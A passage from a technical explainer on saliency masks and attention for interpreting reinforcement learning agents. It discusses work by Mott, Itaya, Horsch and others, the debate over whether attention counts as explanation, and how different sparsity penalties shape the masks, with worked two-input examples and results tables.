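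In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a single generator on frames from a random policy playing three Atari games. They then froze it and trained a new agent on each game. These agents did about as well as agents with a generator made for their own game. The frozen generator's masks also helped on games outside its training data. This is useful for faster training, but it limits what the masks can explain. Because the generator was trained before the agents, two agents with opposite strategies would get the same mask for the same frame. At best, such a mask shows where the agent could have looked. The mask can also miss a maze wall that never moves. The wall is easy to copy from the source frame, so the penalty pushes the mask off it, even if the agent needs to know where the wall is.

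Wu and colleagues also trained the same mask on reward alone. The resulting agents sometimes did better and sometimes worse than agents with no mask, and agents with reconstruction-trained masks outperformed both. Training on reward ties the mask more closely to the policy, but evidently it doesn't train the mask reliably.

### Attention over features

Many built-in masks act further inside the network, where the image has already become a grid of feature vectors. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an Atari agent of this kind. Convolutional layers turn each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Every cell has a key, k, which determines how much attention it attracts, and a value, v, which holds the content to pass on. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, produces four queries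 q from that memory. For each query, the weight of cell c and the resulting answer are

A_c = exp(q·k_c) / Σ exp(q·k)

answer = Σ A_c v_c

The weights add up to 1 over the grid. The recurrent network receives only the four answers from the current frame. Despite this limit, the agent's median score over 57 games was 407% of the human level, compared with 285% for a large network without attention.

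Laying the weights over the frame gives a picture like a learned mask, but each cell holds information from more than the patch of screen beneath it. Neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart, but with the layer sizes that Mott and colleagues list, each cell draws on 36 by 36 pixels of the current frame, about twenty times the area of its own 8-by-8 square. In Pong, a bright spot on empty background could therefore mark a cell that holds information about the ball nearby.

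The convolutional stage also has a memory, and each cell's update depends partly on its neighbours' previous contents. If the update takes those contents from the same 3-by-3 window as the layer's other input, information can move one cell per step and cross the height of the screen in 26 steps. The recurrent network also receives the previous action and reward, and it can act on answers it remembers, as the "kill shot" Pong agent could act on earlier frames.

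Mott and colleagues checked whether the parts of the picture with low attention weights matter. They took the trained agent, set every attention weight below a tenth of the largest to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and had the agent play four games 15 times each.

| Game | Score with small weights removed, relative to the normal score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
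| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

They conclude that performance does not degrade. The numbers are compatible with that, but also with a loss of a fifth of the score in Breakout. The test is more demanding for some queries than for others, because some attention maps have a sharp peak while others are diffuse. If the weights are nearly equal across the grid, none falls below a tenth of the maximum and the test removes nothing.

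Still, it is an intervention on the running agent, which most work on built-in masks lacks. It supports the claim that strongly weighted cells are sufficient for normal play, but it does not show which pixels influenced those cells or whether the agent needed all of them.

Mott and colleagues also pasted a fish into Seaquest frames at a time and place where fish never appear. The agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. The fish existed only in the pixels, so the shot didn't remove it, and the agent turned back and fired again. The agent clearly responded to the object it attended to in this sequence, but one sequence can't show how often that happens.

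Mask-Attention A3C, from *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021), is simpler. The agent splits into one branch for the policy and one for the value estimate, and each branch multiplies its feature map by its own mask. The masks come after a convolutional memory like the one Mott and colleagues used, so a cell can again contain information from elsewhere on the screen.

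To test the policy mask, Itaya and colleagues replaced it with its inverse, 1−m, while the agent played. Mean scores dropped by more than 90% in all six games. In Breakout the mean fell from 640 to 1.8, close to the 1.2 that random play scores. These drops may not show that the agent needs the regions the mask highlighted, because the layers behind the mask had never trained on inverted masks. For example, a mask with the value 0.9 everywhere highlights no region, but inverting it to 0.1 shrinks all features to a ninth of their usual size, which might be enough to ruin the agent's play. Running the same test with a shuffled mask would show how much of the drop depends on where the mask was bright.

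Pasting objects into Seaquest frames gave more specific evidence. When a full oxygen gauge was pasted in while the submarine was rising to refill, the submarine kept rising for two of the frames shown and then dived. The dive suggests that the agent relied on the gauge, but the policy mask did not mark it in the first frame after the change, perhaps because the memory delayed the response.

### Closing links and counting paths

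In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) mask the connections inside the policy instead of the pixels. An input mask is supposed to make the policy robust on new levels, but they are concerned that its generator, an ordinary network that reads the whole frame, may itself fail on those levels.

A convolutional network first cuts the image into tokens, one feature vector per region, and adds a code for each token's position. In the attention layers that follow, tokens read from one another. A final layer collects what it needs into a single vector, from which the policy head computes the action. In each layer, a coin flip decides whether token i may read token j:

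M_ij ~ Bernoulli( σ( q̃_i·k̃_j + β ) )

Here σ is the sigmoid, which turns the score into a probability. The vectors q̃ and k̃ are separate from those that set the attention weights, and β controls how many links are open at the start of training. A coin flip has no useful derivative, so Horsch and colleagues use a standard approximation, the Gumbel-Softmax trick, to let gradients through. If the flip gives 0, the link contributes nothing:

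h_i = Σ_j M_ij e_ij v_j / Σ_j M_ij e_ij, with e_ij = exp( q_i·k_j / √d )

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Unlike a sigmoid mask, this produces exact zeros.

Closing a link does not isolate a token, because its information can travel through others. Each layer also has a residual connection, which adds a token's old content to whatever it has just read, so a token keeps its content even if all its links are closed. A picture of one layer's attention misses both routes. Horsch and colleagues count them with a path matrix, which they adapt from work on causal world models. In essence it is the product

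A_out = M_out (M_L + I) ⋯ (M_2 + I)(M_1 + I)

where L is the number of layers and the identity matrix I stands for the residual connections. Each entry of A_out is the number of open routes from one input token to the output.

Take a Pong policy with two tokens, the ball and the opponent's paddle, and a single layer before the final one. The ball token reads the paddle token, the paddle token reads nothing, and the output reads only the ball token. Then

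A_out = (1 0) · ( (0 1; 0 0) + I ) = (1 0) · (1 1; 0 1) = (1 1)

with semicolons separating the rows. The final layer's attention covers only the ball, yet there is one path from each token. The paddle's position reaches the output inside the ball token.

The sparsity penalty acts on the total number of paths:

loss = ( α − |A_out| / μ )²

|A_out| is the sum of the entries and μ is its largest possible value, which is 6 in the example, so a third of the paths are open. Horsch and colleagues set α to 0.05 for their main results, after which the policy should use about 5% of its paths. Because the difference is squared, the loss also rises if the policy uses fewer.

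A policy can stay well below the 5% target for open paths while using every region of the screen. With n tokens and L layers before the final one, the maximum number of paths is n(n+1)^L. If the output is linked directly to every token and all other links are closed, n paths remain open, which is a share of 1/(n+1)^L. For 64 tokens and one layer before the final one, this is 1.5%. Finding out which regions the policy uses requires looking at the individual entries of A_out. A zero entry is informative, but a positive one might belong to a path with hardly any weight.

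The architecture reduces, but does not eliminate, the influence that masked content can have through the mask generator. In the first layer, whether a link opens depends only on the two tokens it connects, while a single value in a MaDi mask can depend on the entire frame. But whether a link from i to j opens depends partly on what j contains, so token j can affect token i slightly even when the link is closed. The tokens also come from a convolutional network and may draw on overlapping parts of the input. Horsch and colleagues explicitly assume that the features in an observation are reasonably separate.

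They trained agents on Procgen, a set of games that generates new levels, using 200 levels per game for training and 100 unseen ones for testing. The comparison includes dense attention (the same kind of policy with every link open) and dense attention behind a pixel mask like MaDi's. The table gives mean returns over ten training runs.

| Game and levels | Dense attention | Pixel mask | Sparse masked attention |
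|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball, unseen | 3.85 | 4.86 | 10.95 |
| Dodgeball, training | 5.33 | 6.81 | 13.24 |
| Maze, unseen | 4.88 | 4.49 | 5.41 |
| Maze, training | 5.78 | 6.34 | 9.77 |

The sparse policy beat both alternatives on unseen levels in all ten games. The gain was large in Dodgeball, where an agent mostly has to react to what is near it, and small in Maze, where the route depends on almost the entire screen. Horsch and colleagues expected this pattern and saw a similar contrast when they varied α.

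Much of the sparse policy's advantage in Dodgeball comes from learning the game better, because it was already far ahead on the training levels. It also kept more of its return on new levels, losing 17% where the other two lost 28% and 29%. But in Maze it lost 45%, compared with 16% for dense attention and 29% for the pixel mask. The pixel mask may have been at a disadvantage, since Horsch and colleagues don't mention giving it the blended photographs that MaDi depends on.

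They show attention pictures from single Dodgeball and Maze frames as evidence that the policy relies on sensible things. In Dodgeball, dense attention covers distant enemies and bits of wall, while the sparse policy's attention stays close to the agent, even on unseen levels. They take this as a sign that the mask has generalised well. However, they only inspected the pictures, and did not test whether the action stayed the same when a distant enemy moved or changed when a nearby one did. High returns don't show that the pictures are accurate either, because an agent can play well while its attention picture misrepresents how.

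### Is attention explanation?

Language researchers had this argument years earlier, about text classifiers in which a recurrent network reads the words and an attention layer weights them. Jain and Wallace ran two tests on the weights. The first compared them with gradient scores and with the effect of deleting each word. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was only 0.37, where 1 means identical order. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65.

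In their other test, Jain and Wallace looked for different attention weights that give the same output. In one negative review, the attention fell mainly on "waste", but weights that fell on "was" instead gave the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts, and shuffling the weights often changed the output little. They argue that when two incompatible sets of weights give the same prediction, neither can be taken to show its cause.

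Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that the trained attention layer would not have produced the alternative weights, and that searching separately for each text makes them easy to find. An average film review in the data has 179 words, and the classifier combines them into a single number, so there are bound to be many sets of weights that give the same result. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

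In a stricter test, they trained a whole second model to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the attention could not move as far as in Jain and Wallace's search. They then gave each model's weights to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. On film reviews, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second model's weights, so the original weights had captured something useful about the words. On one of the four datasets, medical notes about anaemia, the second model's weights did as well as the original ones.

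Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results call for caution about treating attention as faithful. Later studies suggest that it also depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reported that the second-model method failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that alternative weights were harder to find for one variant of the model than for the ordinary one. On a set of newsgroup posts, shuffling the weights lowered the ordinary model's score by 14 points and the variant's by 66, although both had been about equally accurate before the shuffling. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), predicted that the question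 would not be resolved soon.

The point about encoders applies most directly to agents. Jain and Wallace suspect that attention explained predictions poorly because the recurrent network had mixed all the words before the attention layer weighted them. Mott and colleagues' grid and the feature maps in Mask-Attention A3C have the same problem, because they mix information from different pixels before attention is applied. A mask on raw pixels avoids this, but the generator that produces the mask still takes the whole image as input.

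Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest check, also worth copying, was to freeze the attention at equal weights and retrain the classifiers. On two news datasets, the score barely changed. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Itaya and colleagues' scores allow a rough version of this check for agents. In Breakout, their best agent without masks averaged 662 points and their best with both masks 640, so the game doesn't require a mask. In Seaquest, the averages were 2,728 and 6,702, and only the agent with both masks learned to refill its oxygen. Seaquest is therefore the better game for studying what those masks do. The Breakout agent still collapsed when Itaya and colleagues inverted its mask, which shows that a network can depend on a component that its task doesn't require.

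The search for alternative weights transfers less well to agents. A second agent that took the same actions with a different mask would be a different policy, so its mask would not be evidence against the first agent's mask. It is also harder to show that two agents choose the same actions than that two classifiers give the same labels, because one different action can lead to frames that the other agent never encounters.

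*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to find out which inputs matter, since saliency methods exist for that purpose. Applying a saliency method to an agent with a built-in mask would mean changing the raw frame and rerunning the whole policy, including the mask generator. The result would then include the effect of any information that bypasses the mask, whether through the generator, a residual connection or a wide feature. But the generator was not trained on frames with parts removed, so the choice of fill value would again affect the result.

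## Choosing a sparsity penalty

A mask that keeps the whole frame reproduces the policy's behaviour perfectly, so Stalder et al. and Zuo et al. both add a penalty on the mask's area.

Built-in masks behave the same way. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train a mask generator together with an image classifier. When they left out the sparsity term, the masks came out almost uniformly white, and the classifier reached 74.92% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, both with and without the mask. (MaDi manages without a penalty only because Grooten and colleagues blend photographs into its training frames.)

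A penalty also darkens pixels that the policy ignores, and even a tiny penalty per pixel is enough. Without one, the generator may leave such a pixel bright, dark or anything in between, because every mask value gives the same mismatch. A larger penalty starts to remove pixels that the policy does use, and the form of the penalty affects which ones are removed.

### An L1 penalty on two inputs

The simplest form is the L1 norm that SSINet uses:

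α‖m‖₁ = α Σᵢ mᵢ

Every pixel costs α per unit of brightness, however bright it already is. A policy with only two inputs is enough to see the consequences. Let b stand for the position of the Pong ball and e for that of the opponent's paddle, and let the policy output z = 0.3b + 0.7e. In the current frame both inputs equal 1, so z = 1, of which the ball supplies 30% and the paddle 70%. Each input has one mask value, and the mask minimises

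½(z − z_masked)² + α(m_b + m_e), with z_masked = 0.3m_b + 0.7m_e

Let r = z − z_masked be the shortfall. Brightening the ball slightly lowers the first term at a rate of 0.3r and raises the penalty at a rate of α, so it reduces the total loss when 0.3r > α. Brightening the paddle does so when 0.7r > α. The paddle's condition is easier to meet, so the ball fades first as α increases.

While α is small, the paddle's mask value m_e stays at 1 and the shortfall is r = 0.3(1 − m_b), where m_b is the ball's mask value. The ball's value settles where 0.3r = α, so m_b = 1 − α/0.09. This is 0.67 at α = 0.03 and 0 at α = 0.09. Once the ball is fully masked out, the shortfall is 0.3, and the paddle stays fully visible until α exceeds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Above that, m_e = (0.7 − α)/0.49, which reaches 0 at α = 0.7 and leaves the mask empty.

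| Penalty weight α | Mask (ball, paddle) | Output from the masked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | (0.67, 1) | 0.90 |
| 0.09 to 0.21 | (0, 1) | 0.70 |
| 0.35 | (0, 0.71) | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and above | (0, 0) | 0 |

At penalty weights between 0.09 and 0.21, the mask leaves out an input that supplies 30% of the output, and a viewer can't tell this from the picture. The mask stays the same throughout this range, so someone who tries several weights could easily take its stability as a sign that it is right. Brightness doesn't measure contribution either. At α = 0.03, the ball is two thirds as bright as the paddle but supplies less than half as much of the output.

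Shi and colleagues raise α step by step and treat the features that survive longest as the most important. This gives the right order in the example only because both inputs carry the same penalty. Suppose the paddle covers four pixels and the ball one, so that the penalty is α(m_b + 4m_e). Brightening the paddle now improves the objective only while 0.7r > 4α, so the ball takes priority, and for α between about 0.12 and 0.21 the mask shows only the ball. Features fade according to their contribution per pixel, so a large object can disappear before a small one that matters less to the policy.

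Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, raise a more general objection in their work on image classifiers. The model's response and the mask's area are in different units, and α, which sets the trade-off between them, has no clear meaning. Different values of α give different masks, with no obvious way to compare them.

### When either cue would do

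If the policy is instead z = max(b, e), which is plausible in Pong if the opponent's paddle stays level with the ball, both inputs still equal 1. Once one of them is visible, showing the other adds nothing to the output and only increases the L1 penalty, so the best mask shows one input and hides the other. The loss is the same whichever input it shows. The visible input has a brightness of 1 − α, because L1 dims even the inputs it keeps. Showing both at half brightness is worse, since max(0.5, 0.5) is only 0.5.

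The penalty therefore makes the mask favour one cue over the other, even though nothing in the policy does. The choice could depend on the generator's random starting weights, which cue is easier to detect, or which covers fewer pixels. Retraining the generator from different starting weights may show that the choice is arbitrary, if the mask switches from the ball to the paddle. If the mask doesn't switch, the choice could still be arbitrary, because every run may favour the smaller cue.

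Either input is sufficient on its own, so a mask that shows only the ball correctly identifies a sufficient input, as would a mask that shows only the other one. Someone who tests the first mask by hiding the ball may still conclude that the mask is wrong, because removing either input alone changes nothing.

A single-cue mask can also come from a policy that always relies on both cues. With z = 0.5b + 0.5e, the loss depends only on the sum m_b + m_e. At α = 0.25 the best sum is 1, so the masks (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) are equally good. We therefore can't tell from the mask (1, 0) alone whether the policy adds the two inputs together or needs only one of them, no matter which.

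*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) gives a particularly clear example from text models. A network trained to decide whether a list contains more of one digit than another, such as more 8s than 1s, was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have been counting both. But a search for the smallest subset of the list that preserved the answer always returned a single digit. De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias. Once the answer is known, one 8 is enough to reproduce it, but the network needed the other digits to work out the answer in the first place.

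Their remedy keeps the same penalty but restricts the mask network's input to the model's internal states up to a chosen layer. With only the first layer, where the model had not yet combined the digits with the question, the network spread importance evenly over the whole list. With the next layer included, it spread importance evenly over the 8s and the 1s and discarded the other digits. In a related test that masked internal states instead of digits, the method's scores matched the known correct answer almost exactly (a divergence of 0.00, compared with 0.27 for the exhaustive search).

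This is relevant to SSINet, whose decoder reads the output of the agent's own encoder and so can use the results of the agent's processing to choose which pixels to keep. A decoder that read only early features would be less able to drop pixels based on a decision the agent had not yet made.

### Dimming instead of selecting

An L1 penalty increases with the mask's total brightness, so training can reduce it by darkening the whole mask instead of selecting which pixels to keep. Whether this works depends on how the policy responds to a dark frame.

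Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, prove that a large class of networks doesn't mind at all. Bias terms are the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Without them, multiplying the input of a convolution, a pooling step, a ReLU or a fully connected layer by a positive constant c multiplies its output by c, so the same is true of the whole network:

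f(c·s) = c·f(s) for every c > 0

All the action scores shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same. If three actions score 2, 1 and 0 at full brightness, they score 0.2, 0.1 and 0 at a tenth of the brightness, and the first action still has the highest score. If the loss only penalises a change in the top action, a mask of 0.1 everywhere causes no mismatch and reduces the L1 penalty by 90%. A mask of 0.01 everywhere reduces it by 99%. The penalty therefore pushes training towards ever darker masks that don't single out any part of the image.

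Training the mask to match exact outputs discourages this dimming, because dimming changes the scores. In the example, dimming to a tenth lowers the probability of the first action from 0.67 to 0.37, and SSINet's squared mismatch between the two sets of probabilities rises from 0 to 0.07. The mismatch grows as the mask gets darker, so further dimming lowers the total loss only if it reduces the penalty term by more than it increases the mismatch term.

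The resistance to dimming is weaker when the policy is confident. Scores of 20, 10 and 0 give the first action a probability of almost exactly 1. Halving the mask, and with it the scores, lowers that probability only to 0.993. The squared mismatch is then less than 0.0001, while the L1 penalty has dropped by half. VisionMask's cross-entropy on the chosen action has the same weakness. Comparing raw scores instead of probabilities avoids the problem, because the scores differ by a factor of two however confident the policy is. Some dimming still remains, as in the two-input example, where the values are 0.67 and 0.71.

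Ordinary networks have bias terms, which usually limit how far an image can be dimmed before the output changes. When Geng and colleagues darkened the test images of several classifiers, the accuracy of a standard ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, fell from 75.4% to 66.7% at a quarter of the brightness and 47.3% at a tenth. A smaller network on CIFAR-100 fell from 67.6% to 19.9% at a quarter. The ImageNet classifier would therefore tolerate much more dimming than the smaller network. An agent's tolerance is easy to measure by multiplying whole frames by 0.5 or 0.25 and recording how often its action changes.

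However, an empty mask can also match the policy's action because of bias terms, which make a network favour some outputs even when the frame is completely black. Geng and colleagues found that well-known image classifiers strongly favour certain classes on such an image. If a driving policy steers straight ahead on a black frame, an empty mask matches its action whenever the road is straight.

The scaling argument applies when the fill value is black. With any other fill value r, a mask that is c everywhere blends the frame s with the fill, giving c·s + (1 − c)·r. If r is the game's background, the objects lose contrast but the background stays unchanged. The policy may still recognise the objects, so a faint uniform mask is a warning sign in this case too.

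### Asking for a particular area

VisionMask's area term, |mean(m) − a_max|, penalizes distance from a target area. Above the target, it acts like L1 and pushes every pixel down equally. Below the target, it pushes every pixel up, whether or not the pixel is useful. A Pong ball covers far less than 1% of the screen, so if only the ball matters and the target is 5%, the term pushes the mask to brighten irrelevant pixels. The path penalty of Horsch and colleagues shares this property. Replacing the absolute value with max(mean(m) − a_max, 0) would make the target a true upper limit.

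This term depends only on the average brightness, so dimming satisfies it as well as selection does. Fong and colleagues avoid that by sorting. They arrange all the mask values in increasing order and compare them with an ideal list r_a, in which the last share a of the values are ones and all the others are zeros:

R_a(m) = ‖sort(m) − r_a‖²

A uniformly grey mask is far from this list even if its average is right. The term still needs a weight, but Fong and colleagues make it so large that the mask's area is practically fixed, so the exact weight matters little. The optimiser then only has to find the best mask of that area. Fong and colleagues repeat this for areas from 5% to 80% of the image and report the smallest area at which the classifier scores at least as high as on the full image.

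In one example, a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image, and blurring about 20% lowered the score as much as blurring everything. These percentages are easier to interpret than a penalty weight. For an agent, the objective should be to keep the output as close as possible to the original rather than make it as high as possible, because a region that makes the policy more certain also changes its behaviour.

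Stalder and colleagues set a minimum area a and a maximum area b instead of a single target. They sort the mask values in decreasing order, q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ …, and add

(1/n) Σ_{i ≤ an} (1 − qᵢ) + (1/n) Σ_{i > bn} qᵢ

The first sum requires the brightest share a of the pixels to be fully visible, and the second requires everything beyond the brightest share b to be dark. This term doesn't favour any mask size between those two limits. The full loss also includes the average brightness, which favours smaller masks within that range. The minimum prevents an empty mask, but it doesn't ensure that the classifier uses the pixels the mask shows.

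### Gates that are open or closed

A mask value of 0.3 is hard to interpret, because the policy still sees the pixel. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, therefore give each pixel a gate zᵢ that is either open (1) or closed (0), and learn the probability θᵢ that it is open. The penalty charges for the expected number of open gates:

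α E[Σᵢ zᵢ] = α Σᵢ θᵢ

This penalty has the same formula as L1 applied to θ, but it behaves differently in training because the policy never receives a dimmed pixel. A gate with θ = 0.5 passes the ball at full brightness half of the time and blocks it the other half.

In the two-input example with z = 0.3b + 0.7e, showing both inputs gives a loss of 2α. Showing only the paddle gives ½ × 0.3² + α = 0.045 + α, and showing nothing gives 0.5. Showing only the ball is always worse than showing only the paddle. The average loss over independent gates is linear in each θ, so it can't be lower than the loss of the best fixed choice. That choice is to show both inputs up to α = 0.045, only the paddle between 0.045 and 0.455, and nothing above 0.455. At α = 0.06, L1 would still show the ball at a third of its brightness, while the gates have already removed it. Gates therefore avoid dimming the ball,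 but they still remove this 30% input, and more abruptly than L1 does.

Gates are harder to train, for the same reason as the coin flips in sparse masked attention. A common workaround is the hard concrete distribution from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017). The method draws a random number from a smooth distribution between 0 and 1, stretches the range slightly past both ends, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Many of the values are then exactly 0 or 1, while the rest stay in between and provide gradients.

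De Cao and colleagues use these gates and count every value that isn't exactly zero, on the grounds that any other value leaks information. Under such a count, a pixel at 0.1 costs as much as one at full brightness, so dimming saves nothing. A comparison of two masks with ten pixels each brings out how differently the penalties treat the same average brightness:

| Penalty | All ten pixels at 0.3 | Three pixels at 1, seven at 0 |
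|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 3 | 3 |
| Distance from a target area of 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum area 20%, maximum area 50% | 0.29 | 0 |
| Number of non-zero values | 10 | 3 |

De Cao and colleagues also set a limit on the mismatch rather than weighing it against the count. They minimise the count while keeping the change in output within a chosen tolerance, and the training procedure adjusts the weight to enforce this limit. People can argue about what the tolerance should be. In the two-input example, a tolerance of 0.1 requires both gates to be open, while 0.3 allows the ball's gate to close.

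### A target for the spread of values

Formby and colleagues object to L1 because dimming can satisfy it, and they prescribe how the mask values should be distributed instead. Their target is a Beta distribution, a family of distributions over the range from 0 to 1, with parameters 0.2 and 0.5. With both parameters below 1, its density piles up at the two ends, so most pixels should be nearly black or nearly white. For each mask they compute the mean μ and the variance v of its values, fit a Beta distribution to them, and charge for its divergence from the target:

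KL( Beta(μk, (1−μ)k) ‖ Beta(0.2, 0.5) ), with k = μ(1−μ)/v − 1

The penalty is enormous for a uniformly grey mask, where v is 0 and k is infinite, so it rules out uniform dimming. It is also enormous for a perfectly black-and-white mask, where k = 0. Formby and colleagues want soft edges, so they set the target between these extremes, at k = 0.7. The term uses only the mean and the variance, so it doesn't affect where the bright pixels are.

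The target's mean is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. On ImageNet, the finished masks averaged about 50% brightness, so the other loss terms evidently pushed them well above the target. Formby and colleagues also don't compare the penalty with L1. Their ablation removes the sparsity term, which shows that the method needs some sparsity penalty but doesn't show that it has to be this one.

The target also worked poorly on ultrasound scans, which have large black borders. Hiding the borders was enough to meet the target, so the masks kept most of the scan itself. An L1 penalty would also lead masks to hide the borders, but it would still penalize whatever they left visible. Atari games with mostly black screens could cause the same problem, because if 70% of the frame is empty, a mask can meet a 70% target by hiding only the empty part.

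### Sparse attention without a penalty

Built-in attention can produce zeros without any extra loss term. The usual softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, replace it with the closest set of non-negative weights that add up to 1:

sparsemax(x) = argmin_p ‖p − x‖², which gives pᵢ = max(xᵢ − τ, 0)

The threshold τ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. For the scores 2, 1.5 and 0.1, τ is 1.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, whereas softmax would give 0.57, 0.35 and 0.09. In an attention agent for Atari, the zero weight would mean that the third grid cell contributes nothing, and nobody would have to set small weights to zero afterwards.

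There is no α to choose, but nothing forces the weights to be sparse. Doubling the three scores to 4, 3 and 0.2 gives weights of 1, 0 and 0, while shrinking them towards zero makes the weights nearly equal. The network learns the scale of its scores from the task, so its weights become sparse only if that helps with the task. The weights also have to add up to 1 in every frame, even when nothing on the screen matters. A cell with a weight of 0.5 may therefore be essential, or it may be one of two irrelevant cells that share the total.

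In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) liken sparsemax to feature selection with an L1 penalty and explain a text classifier's decisions by the words with non-zero weights. Sparsemax reduced accuracy very little. On film reviews, their classifier reached 91.5% with sparsemax and 91.8% with softmax, whereas one that used random on-off gates reached 87.0%. However, their classifiers pass the text through a recurrent network before weighting the words, so a word with zero weight may still affect the result.

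### Which penalty for which claim

Gates or a fixed area with sorted values are the natural choice for claiming that a region is sufficient, because they either show part of the image to the policy or hide it. The remaining mismatch should be reported next to the picture, since the mask (0, 1) in the two-input example reproduces only 70% of the output. For image classifiers, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses a stricter standard, the minimal sufficient pixel set, which preserves the classification and contains no unnecessary pixels. For the policy max(b, e), the ball and the paddle each form such a set, so it is safer to write "a sufficient region" than "the sufficient region".

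Adding a penalty to a sufficiency loss cannot show which inputs are necessary. That requires an objective that rewards changing the output by removing a region, with a penalty that keeps the region as small as possible. For max(b, e), the smallest such region is both inputs together. Chang and colleagues compared the two objectives and found more artefacts in the removal masks. They suspect that with 1,000 classes it is too easy to find a few pixels whose removal favours some other class. Agents have fewer actions, but when a policy is almost undecided, removing a few pixels can also easily change its action. Requiring a uniform output on the remainder, as VisionMask does, is harder to satisfy by accident.

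A mask that is supposed to show everything the policy relies on needs the weakest penalty that still removes the pixels the policy ignores. Stalder and colleagues permit a range of mask areas because they want to include regions of lower but still significant importance, which suits this purpose better than a steep L1 penalty. Their method doesn't guarantee a complete mask, and Formby and colleagues warn against reading their own mask as a full account of the classifier's decision.

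Mask size is a poor basis for comparing agents when the masks were trained with a target area or a target distribution, because whoever trained them largely chose the size in advance. An L1 or count penalty leaves the size free to vary, but a fair comparison then requires both the same penalty weight and policy outputs on the same scale. Doubling both weights in the two-input policy to 0.6 and 1.4 quadruples every threshold, so at α = 0.3 the ball is still partly visible, although the policy relies on it in the same proportion as before. The smallest mask area that keeps the policy's output within a fixed relative tolerance is a better basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on that scale.

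## Setting the strength of the penalty

Finding the smallest mask that keeps the policy's output within a tolerance requires training masks at several penalty strengths and measuring each one. Few researchers have published such a sweep for agents. Most compare a handful of settings, and in some experiments the penalty changes the policy as well as the mask.

### The area term in Super Mario Bros.

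Zuo and colleagues trained VisionMask for their Super Mario Bros. agent with and without the area term, and in another experiment with three different target areas. They measured action agreement, the share of test frames for which the policy chooses the same action whether the frame is masked or full. They also computed insertion scores (higher is better), deletion scores (lower is better) and sparseness, measured by the Gini index. The index is 0 when every pixel has the same mask value and approaches 100 when only one pixel has a nonzero value.

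| Experiment and setting | Action agreement (%) | Insertion | Deletion | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss terms: no area term | 96.5 | 56.5 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Loss terms: area term at its default | 95.9 | 67.6 | 20.4 | 62.3 |
| Target area: 40% | 95.8 | 57.0 | 19.5 | 48.1 |
| Target area: 20% | 94.5 | 56.9 | 19.5 | 58.6 |
| Target area: 10% (default) | 95.9 | 57.0 | 19.5 | 79.0 |

At first sight, the area term has almost no drawbacks. Agreement fell by 0.6 points, or about six of the 969 test frames, while insertion rose by 11 points and deletion improved by more than 3. The drop in agreement may be noise, since the 20% target gave agreement more than a point lower than both the 10% and 40% targets, for no apparent reason.

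The gain in insertion is also uncertain. The default setting appears in both experiments, but its insertion score is 67.6 in one and 57.0 in the other. Its sparseness also differs between the two, and a third value, 82.3, appears in the main comparison with other methods. Zuo and colleagues don't explain these differences. The 10.6-point gap between the insertion scores is nearly as large as the improvement credited to the area term, and 57.0 is about what the masks scored without any area term. Comparisons within one experiment may still hold, but measuring how much insertion varies by chance would require repeated training runs.

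Tightening the target from 40% to 10% raised sparseness from 48.1 to 79.0, but the penalty trains the mask to be sparse, so this isn't evidence of a better explanation. Insertion stayed at 57, but it depends only on how the mask ranks the pixels, and a penalty can darken the low-ranked ones without changing their order. Agreement is the most useful measure here, and it was as high with the 10% target as with the 40% target. The experiment therefore stopped too early, since targets of 5%, 2% and 1% might have shown where the agent starts to act differently.

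The sparseness values give a rough check on whether the masks met their targets. A black-and-white mask that keeps a share *a* of the pixels has a Gini index of 1 − *a*, so the three targets should give 60, 80 and 90. The measured values are 11 to 21 points lower, so either the masks were larger than their targets or they contained a lot of grey.

A sparser map isn't necessarily more faithful. On the same game, the sparsest masks came from LIME, which estimates the importance of image regions by hiding some of them and fitting a simple linear model to the results. Their sparseness was 98.3, but they preserved the action in only 78.7% of frames. When Zuo and colleagues replaced their area term with the minimum and maximum areas that Stalder and colleagues use, sparseness rose from 62.3 to 73.8, but insertion fell from 67.6 to 64.3.

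### A classifier trained with and without sparsity

Formby and colleagues found larger effects in their CIFAR-100 classifier. Without the sparsity term, the masks were nearly white and had an insertion score of 27. Adding the term raised the insertion score to 61 but lowered accuracy on masked images from 75% to 67%.

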